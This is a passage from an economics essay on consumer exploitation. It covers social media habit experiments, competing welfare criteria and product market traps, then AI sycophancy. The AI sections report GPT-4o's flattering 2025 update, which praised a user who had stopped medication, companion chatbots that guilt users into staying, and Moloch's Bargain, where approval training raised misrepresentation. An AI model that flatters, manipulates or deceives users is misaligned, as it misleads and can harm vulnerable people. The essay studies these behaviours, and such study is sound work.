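| Payment they need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need if the others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

Students who didn't use TikTok would pay even more, $65 on average, for the others to leave. For comparison, the researchers also asked about map apps, and the average user would have needed to be paid to accept a shutdown for everyone.

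The result is stronger for TikTok, where 60 percent of users would pay for everyone to leave for four weeks, compared with 46 percent of Instagram users. But a four-week break differs from abolition, and only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without the app, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users.

Only about half of the users the researchers approached agreed to take part. The mass exit also never took place. It required the researchers to recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, which they never did, although students in the Instagram study put the chance at about 45 percent.

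### Treating choices as proof of benefit

By the standard of revealed preference, people's choices are proof of what is good for them. Students who need to be paid $55 to leave TikTok must, by that standard, get at least $55 of value from it, so nobody is exploiting them.

Habits don't necessarily change this verdict. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed a theory of rational addiction, in which even an addict may be following a sensible plan. Past use builds up a stock of habit, which Allcott and colleagues write as

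s(t+1) = ρ × [s(t) + x(t)]

where x(t) is use in period t, s(t) is the stock of habit and ρ is the share that survives into the next period. A larger stock makes further use more attractive. A rational addict knows this and starts the habit only if its benefits outweigh its later costs. Learning the guitar has a similar structure, since practice makes playing more enjoyable, and nobody thinks of guitar teachers as exploiting their students.

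The phone experiment could test two of the theory's predictions. Rational addicts shouldn't pay for time limits, because a limit only removes options. They should also cut back in advance when they learn that a habit is about to become more expensive. Participants heard about the $2.50 payments three weeks before the payments began, and cutting back early would have weakened the habit and made the money easier to earn.

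According to the model, participants would have cut their use by 16 minutes a day while they waited if they had taken this fully into account. In the second half of the wait, they cut it by only about 2 minutes. They had cut it by more in the first half, whereas someone planning ahead would have cut more in the second. Participants predicted quite accurately that the payments would have lasting effects, so ignorance of the habit doesn't explain why they did so little about it.

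This is good evidence that rational addiction does not describe the average participant. The theory may still describe many individuals, since 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount. Revealed preference also has a more basic problem, because the same person chose both to scroll and to set a limit. If every choice proves benefit, we need a rule for choices that conflict.

### When choices conflict

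In 2009, Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule under which one option counts as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. An analyst can ignore a choice only with evidence that the person misunderstood the options, as Norma did when she mistook a box of pears for bananas.

The rule works well for hidden fees, because we can set aside the choices of customers who didn't see the charge. But people who open Instagram know what it is. Participants set limits that would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because they overrode the limits. Setting a limit counts in favour of less use and overriding it counts in favour of more, and neither choice involves an obvious misunderstanding. The rule therefore doesn't settle how to judge most of the time that Allcott and colleagues attribute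 to self-control problems.

Participants without payments or limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent, which was the clearest mistake in the experiment but a small one.

The main objection to Bernheim and Rangel's rule is that it is least useful in the cases where people most want an answer. The more strongly an urge pulls against a person's plans, the more their choices conflict, and the less we can conclude from the rule. Its defenders can reply that when a person's choices conflict, an economist should not claim to know which one is right.

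### The self that plans ahead

Allcott and colleagues count social media use as excessive if it exceeds what people would choose for themselves in advance. By this long-run standard, which O'Donoghue and Rabin considered natural in most situations, the 48 minutes a day are overuse.

The loss to each person is small. The limits removed 24 minutes a day, and those minutes were worth at most $1.09 an hour less than the time they took up. The average shortfall is half of that, so the loss is about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. The policy brief puts the total for all American users at about $20 billion a year, but it also cites estimates that individual platforms provide $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year in benefits. A platform can therefore exploit its users for part of the day and still leave them better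 off than if it didn't exist.

The same standard separates addictive features from merely engaging ones. If a platform improves its recommendations, people may want to spend more time on it, even when planning ahead. If it adds a feature that people would switch off in advance but can't resist, they also spend more time on it and are worse off. Researchers can't tell these cases apart using only data on time spent.

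The distinction now matters in court. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. But the verdict doesn't settle which features are addictive in this sense, and Allcott and colleagues say that lawmakers and courts still need more research on that.

The main objection is that plans also depend on the mood in which people make them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack when they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. The phone experiment may have a similar weakness, because its surveys asked people about their ideal use and then guided them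 through setting limits to match. Allcott and colleagues think the limits would have had less effect without this guidance.

The effects on well-being only modestly support the planning self. The paid group scored slightly higher on a well-being measure, mostly because they could concentrate better. Neither the payments nor the limits had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

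### The search for a true preference

Infante and colleagues object to a broader practice they call preference purification. When people choose inconsistently, many behavioural economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They see no reason to believe that such an agent exists, or that removing the shell would reveal what it wants.

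One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, but students who already had the mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Such a large difference is hard to defend, but it doesn't tell us what a mug is really worth to the students.

The $55 that students would need to be paid to leave TikTok may partly reflect a dislike of losing something they already have. But that dislike should also make them reluctant to give up TikTok as a group, so it can't explain why so many would pay to do so.

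Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If a household pays more than it needs to for exactly the same energy, we can assume it would rather pay less. Their critique therefore doesn't undermine most of the evidence on hidden fees. It is a much stronger objection to claims about urges, where there is no objective ranking like the order of prices.

In *On the Econ within* (2016), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defends behavioural welfare economics by questioning three separate objections: that purified preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying those preferences. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and identifies limits to Sugden's alternative. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is also less exposed to the critique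 because it relies on people's actual choices and doesn't require a hidden preference behind them.

The phone experiment also partly answers this. Participants showed by their behavior that they wanted limits, since they used them and would give up money to keep them. The payments and limits also improved survey measures of addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who had initially shown more interest in cutting back as among those who had shown less. This is decent evidence that the wish to use the apps less is real and fairly stable. It doesn't show that this wish should outrank the wish to keep scrolling, which is a value judgement.

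The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a wider case against paternalism in their book *Escaping Paternalism*. They argue that inconsistent preferences aren't necessarily irrational, and that policymakers have no good reason to treat a person's patient self as the real one. Even if they had one, they would need to know how strong each person's urges are and how much that person already does to control them.

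A tax of $1.09 an hour would correct the average participant's overuse in the phone experiment, but it would charge the same rate to someone with no self-control problem and to someone who overuses the apps by 100 minutes a day. The experiment also excluded the 5 percent of people who already used an app to limit their phone use, so it provides little evidence about people who had found their own solution.

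Allcott and colleagues would rather let people choose their own limits, perhaps starting from a default they can change or turn off. Officials would then need to know much less, and as Glaeser pointed out, they can make mistakes too. But someone still has to choose the default, and people who don't recognise their problem may turn it off.

### The opportunity to get what you want

Sugden proposes to judge markets by the opportunities they give people, without asking what anyone truly prefers. He supports this with a theorem that, in competitive equilibrium, any group of consumers can already make any exchange they might want to make among themselves, leaving aside exchanges in which someone would plainly lose money.

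Suppose apples and pears both sell for $1, and Ann wants to swap three apples for three of Bob's pears. They can both get the same result by buying and selling in the market. If Bob asked for four apples instead, Ann would do better to sell her apples and buy pears, so she wouldn't want the swap. This holds even if Ann's tastes change from hour to hour.

By this criterion, a person who wants to use Instagram tonight gains from being able to do so, even if they regret it tomorrow. They would also gain from being able to buy a strict time limit. The market didn't meet the demand for such limits well in 2020. Few people used limiting apps, but 58 percent of those who had limits in the experiment would give up money to keep them. Outside developers also couldn't build the same tool for iPhones. According to the policy brief, many more tools now exist, though users can override most of the built-in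 ones immediately. So the opportunity criterion can support a complaint against phone makers about missing tools, but not about too much scrolling.

The main objection to this criterion is that it ignores what happens to people after they choose. Someone who sets a limit every morning and overrides it every evening gets what they want both times, so they have lost nothing by this criterion. In a reply to critics of his book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends putting opportunity before welfare, given his contractarian approach, which looks for rules that everyone could accept. That defense may not persuade someone who wants help keeping to their own limits.

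### Wants that sellers create

An older dispute concerns whether a want still counts if the seller created it. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers increasingly create the wants they satisfy, through advertising and through people's desire to keep up with their neighbours. He imagined demons giving a man a passion for silk shirts or orange squash each morning. We might praise whoever supplied the shirts, unless the supplier had raised the demons. Galbraith concluded that if production creates wants, satisfying them is a poor argument for producing more.

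Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that this conclusion doesn't follow. He argued that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from basic needs such as food and shelter. Nobody would want literature if no one had ever written any, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek accepted that producers influence tastes, but he thought that no single producer could determine them.

Sugden takes a similar view of an airport traveller who wants a cinnamon roll only after smelling one. He thinks the want is still the traveller's own, and that persuasion without deception is a normal part of a free society, as it is in politics, religion and science.

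Hayek is right that a want can be learned and still be one's own. But people can also wish they had never acquired a want, and the student experiment offers a way to check whether they do. Map apps also created a want that hardly anyone had before. Yet in *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that only 5 percent of respondents would prefer a world without map apps. For Instagram, the figure was 58 percent of all respondents, including non-users.

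The researchers also surveyed 500 Americans and found a similar pattern for some other products. Forty-four percent of people who owned a luxury brand would prefer a world without it, and 91 percent of iPhone owners would rather have a new model every two years than every year. Respondents had nothing at stake when they answered, so these answers are weaker evidence than the choices about TikTok.

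### A trap without a mistake

People can also end up worse off even when nobody makes a mistake or gives in to an urge. The average TikTok user in the student experiment would pay $24 for a campus without TikTok, but quitting while everyone else stayed would make them $55 worse off. If a campus without TikTok is worth zero to them, one where everyone uses it is worth −$24, and being the only one to quit is worth −$79. Using TikTok is therefore the sensible choice for each student, although together they would be better off without it.

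Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It requires that non-users become worse off as others take up the product, for example because they miss out on what their friends are discussing. Actual non-users would pay $65 to have others leave TikTok, which fits this account. But these figures are averages, and many students would rather keep the app.

A fully informed user with perfect self-control could face the same choice, so time limits and warnings don't solve the problem. Revealed preference doesn't detect a product market trap because it assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays the same. The transaction test for dark patterns wouldn't detect it either, since each student chooses consistently. Sugden's theorem doesn't rule it out because the theorem covers exchanges of goods, not agreements to leave TikTok together. A product market trap is therefore a separate failure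 from exploitation, though a platform can profit from both.

Platforms can also worsen a trap by making it more unpleasant to be left out. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of iPhones, which display texts from Android users in green bubbles instead of blue ones, showing who doesn't have an iPhone. This may increase demand for iPhones without making them any better.

A person can have a self-control problem and also be in a trap. The researchers asked students who would prefer a world without an app why they still used it. Of those asked about Instagram, 76 percent mentioned fear of missing out and 11 percent mentioned addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40 and 33 percent, so self-control tools would probably help a larger share of TikTok users than of Instagram users.

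Competition is poorly suited to ending a trap if rivals have to win users one at a time. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if a ban removed everyone from TikTok than if only they left. Agreements to leave are also fragile. Even if the researchers asked everyone else to leave TikTok, the average student would still need to be paid $39 to do the same.

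Some American parents have tried to solve a similar problem with a pledge called Wait Until 8th. They promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The promise takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade at a school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. More than 145,000 families have joined, according to Allcott and colleagues.

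## How AI developers acted on user approval

Social media companies choose which posts people see, while developers of AI assistants shape every sentence the user reads and can train the assistant on whether users liked its earlier answers. If people like flattery, this training can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

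On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT answers. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

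### How approval outweighed other signals

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. A model learns first from a large body of text, then from examples of ideal answers, and then through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

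The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including some to the model's memory, had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks ChatGPT about a plan to quit their job and open a café. A frank answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval makes up a share w of the total, the scores are

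frank answer: (1 − w) × 8 + w × 5 = 8 − 3w

flattering answer: (1 − w) × 5 + w × 9 = 5 + 4w

The flattering answer wins when w is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Suppose w starts at 20 percent and two changes each add 15 percentage points. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins by 6.95 to 6.4. With both, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5 and training makes flattery more likely, an effect that a company would miss if it tested each change separately.

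Approval is still useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users press the button soon after reading, before they know whether the café will make money.

### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It launched the update because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

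Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. According to four of them, one candidate version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but OpenAI chose it because of its better test results.

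OpenAI's account lists usage patterns among its A/B test measures, but it doesn't say that daily return visits decided the launch. If the reporting is right, ordinary product testing led OpenAI to choose a flattering model that no one had set out to build, much as a shop can end up with a dark pattern by keeping whichever page sells more. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, a weakness shared by the two-week tests common among subscription firms.

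### Whether the market corrected it

OpenAI reversed the update very quickly. Users complained publicly as soon as they received it. One had received a reply from the model that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. By Sunday night OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

Market discipline works when customers leave or the company expects them to. Neither account reports that users left, and in the tests they had come back more often. The complaints embarrassed OpenAI, and the update broke its published rules against sycophancy. OpenAI may have feared losing users later, but its reversal of the update within three days is better evidence that it responded to bad publicity than to competition.

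The correction was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from March called GG, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. Although these cases can't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, they show why it mattered that OpenAI responded to public anger by removing the most blatant flattery but leaving a milder form.

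In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but some users found it colder. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

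This is the clearest reported case of a trade-off between safety and usage, and competition favoured usage. According to the article, Altman announced that month that the company had mitigated the serious problems, and ChatGPT users could now choose a "friendly" personality. The article doesn't report that OpenAI weakened a mental health safeguard to reach the goal.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

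OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but restored it after paying customers complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. The number was probably higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report hundreds of millions of daily users.

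Many of these users campaigned online under the name Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13 percent a practical dependence on it, such as having built a working routine around its quirks. About two thirds expressed neither. A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Some 15 percent were about experiences with GPT-4o and another 15 percent about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

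Researchers disagree about how to interpret the campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites theories that would explain it as a grief reaction rather than a reasoned judgement about lost abilities. That explanation may fit people who called the model a companion, but it is a poor fit for those who lost a tool they used for work.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October 2026 (量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. A month later, users were mourning GPT-5.6 too and calling its replacement inferior (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026). People evidently dislike losing a model they know, so the mourning for GPT-4o is weak evidence that flattery had trapped its users.

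Keep4o supporters said they were better off with the model. Evidence about their health might contradict them, but it is thin. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be partly because lonely or troubled people use chatbots more.

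### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Users who say goodbye are saying what they want, which gives a clearer standard than loyalty does. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested responses to goodbyes on six popular apps that offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of support. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye, 200 times on each app.

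Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. The share was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It focuses on wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and was the only one that sold no premium extras.

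The contrast with Flourish suggests that how an app earns money matters, but Flourish is only one app. Adverts don't explain the differences among the other five, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried them. The audit also can't show whether the companies wanted these replies. A chatbot playing a jealous lover might produce them because stories in its training text contain similar lines.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave each person either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and the person could then leave or stay. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these endings and rated, from 0 to 100, how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

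| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Inclination to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint kept people longest and didn't make them significantly more inclined to quit. Anger at clingy or controlling replies may therefore discourage companies from using those, but companies have little reason to avoid the hint. Mild dark patterns on websites also work without provoking much backlash.

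In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but not enjoyment, which was about 57 out of 100 with or without it. This resembles Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, although it involves curiosity over a minute or two rather than addiction. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept chatting after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

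The measured harm is small, at most about 80 extra seconds. A real app could repeat the hint after every goodbye, but people might learn to ignore it.

### Which revenue rewards time spent

Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and adverts, so they gain when people stay attached. OpenAI's income is more varied, coming from consumer subscriptions, business products, pay-by-use developer access and advertising. By November 2026, business customers supplied more than half of its revenue, according to 吕's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

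A business that buys an assistant to write software can check whether the software works, so flattery should help less in making the sale. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, price cuts and agents that automate work, none of which depends on keeping lonely users talking.

With a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour of conversation uses computing power but brings the provider no extra revenue. Users who stop using the assistant, however, are more likely to cancel. Subscriptions therefore give providers more reason to encourage return visits than long ones, and HH was reportedly favored because users returned to it more often.

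Advertising is the source of revenue most like social media's. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced adverts for the free service and the $8-a-month plan. The company promised that the adverts would not influence answers or appear near topics such as mental health, and wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

By the end of August, OpenAI was earning money from adverts at an annualized rate of $1 billion (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026), roughly 2.5 percent of the company's revenue at its third-quarter pace. OpenAI had forecast $2.5 billion from adverts for 2026, according to The Daily Upside. In most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or results, so a short conversation about which sofa to buy may earn more than a long one about loneliness. But more conversations still create more places for adverts,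 which gives OpenAI some reason to break its promise about time spent.

Personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user, may weaken the link between the time users spend and the money the provider earns. People will probably judge such an agent by whether it finishes the task. But an agent that shops for its user could favour sellers who pay the provider, and the user might never notice.

OpenAI's priorities shifted again in December 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that near-term revenue was now the most important measure, rather than weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. Revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 percent below target. Landymore (2026) adds in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's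 rival Anthropic dominates the business market.

The memo reduces the pressure to raise usage for its own sake. But in January OpenAI had said that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. Brockman also told staff to plan around six months instead of two years. Some costs of exploiting customers take longer than six months to appear, as they did with the European newspaper's automatic renewals.

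### What developers changed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers and to users' long-term satisfaction. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

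User feedback still influences the models. OpenAI said in its release notes that a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow. This isn't necessarily a problem, because users also complain about preachy answers and needless refusals.

Anthropic has published more detailed measurements for its assistant, Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9 percent of these, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Because relationships were a common subject, these figures imply that about a third of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships.

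In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Users also argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects. Across all subjects, the sycophancy rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they didn't.

Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, so the score didn't depend on whether a user was pleased. The researchers then gave newer models the openings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as the version before it, and it also improved on other subjects.

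These results are encouraging, but Anthropic designed the test and used its own model for the grading. Many other things changed between the two versions, so the company says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. The transcripts also don't show what people did with the advice.

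## Whether users and competition reward flattering assistants

Several recent experiments measure whether users prefer a flattering reply to a frank one, and how it affects them. Their results appear to conflict.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of 11 AI models with human judgements. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases on average. Across all tests, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

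The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either backed them or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that was either affirming or disapproving. Those who talked to the affirming assistant rated themselves 25 percent more "in the right" and 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends than those who talked to the disapproving one.

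Participants also rated the affirming replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the affirming assistant more and rated their chance of returning to it 13 percent higher. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", so some seem to have mistaken agreement for an independent opinion. Participants thought less of a reply when told that an AI had written it, but the reply swayed their judgement just as much.

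Cheng and colleagues conclude that flattery harms users but also keeps them coming back, so developers have little incentive to remove it. Akerlof and Shiller make a similar argument. However, Cheng and colleagues' experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they returned to the assistant or damaged a friendship.

### A choice between three styles

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 participants to each discuss a personal situation briefly with three unlabelled assistants. One agreed with the user, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one challenged the user's reasoning. When asked which assistant they most wanted to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the one that agreed.

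These participants were more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Some may therefore have knowingly chosen comfort over more useful advice.

In a longer study, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations with one of these assistants over three weeks or used none. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering assistant became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral assistant. They didn't spend significantly less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. The measured harm is small, although three weeks is a short time for friendships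 to change.

### Thirty economic tasks

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less reason for concern. They gave 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as splitting money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary assistant, or after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

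The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people who began on opposite sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together, closing about a fifth of the gap found when people decided alone. If users had taken the assistant's arguments at face value, they should have ended up further apart, as 82 percent of the 249 experts surveyed predicted.

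The ordinary assistant also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The most likely explanation is that even a biased adviser passes on useful facts and some opposing arguments, and that users who expect flattery can discount it.

With the more sycophantic assistant, 77 percent of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and the two sides' choices hardly converged. So participants were susceptible to flattery, but they didn't reward the assistant for giving more of it. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, a difference that could be due to chance.

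These differences are tiny. Switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points, so a developer would probably gain more from a better model than from adjusting the amount of flattery.

### A scan of 102 other models

To see what companies offer, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the tasks' opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the more flattering one. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already provide roughly the amount of validation users like best.

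The scan covers only first replies on economic tasks. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back, which the scan would miss. The scan could also miss a short-lived change like the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

A stable level of flattery is good evidence against an endless race to flatter more. But Akerlof and Shiller would also predict a stable level once companies have taken every profitable opportunity to flatter. A company that adds flattery for as long as users reward it will stop when users begin to find it annoying, and the amount of flattery at that point may still be bad for them.

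### Why the results differ

The experiments compared flattering assistants with very different alternatives.

| | Personal conflicts | Personal advice | Economic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,405 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Alternative to the flattering assistant | One that disapproved | One neutral and one challenging | An ordinary one, already sycophantic |
| Exposure | One reply or one chat | A short chat with each | Several chats of about three minutes |
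| Which users preferred | Flattering | Flattering (54.6% chose it) | Ordinary, by a small margin |

In the live chats about personal conflicts, the affirming assistant endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. Cheng and colleagues therefore showed that people prefer the usual amount of flattery to disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann showed that people also prefer it to even more flattery. Both results make sense if users like flattery up to a point. Neither experiment tested an assistant slightly franker than usual, which an honest competitor would be most likely to sell.

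How harmful flattery looks also depends on what it is compared with. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral assistant, so they can't tell whether affirmation made people less willing to apologise or disapproval made them more willing. In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a flattering assistant didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Disapproval may therefore explain part of the earlier effect. But Cheng and colleagues also found that people often read neutral replies as agreement, so a neutral assistant may not be a clean comparison either.

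The effect of flattery probably also depends on the subject. An assistant discussing an investment can politely mention facts the user has overlooked, but one discussing a quarrel has heard only one side and may have no facts with which to correct the user. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could do more harm in politics or personal conflicts, although choices in their experiment converged about as much on moral tasks as on others.

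### Training models to win an audience

Companies could also make a model dishonest by training it to win customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small models, Qwen and Llama. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and training made the model more likely to write pitches like the winner. They did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and news posts for simulated social media users. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful.

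Another AI model then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with the more successful of two methods, which also taught the models to predict the audience's comments.

| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
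| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description didn't mention silicone. But some of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose by 14 percent, from about 23 to about 27 flagged pitches out of 1,024.

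The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still increased, but on average disinformation in campaign statements didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

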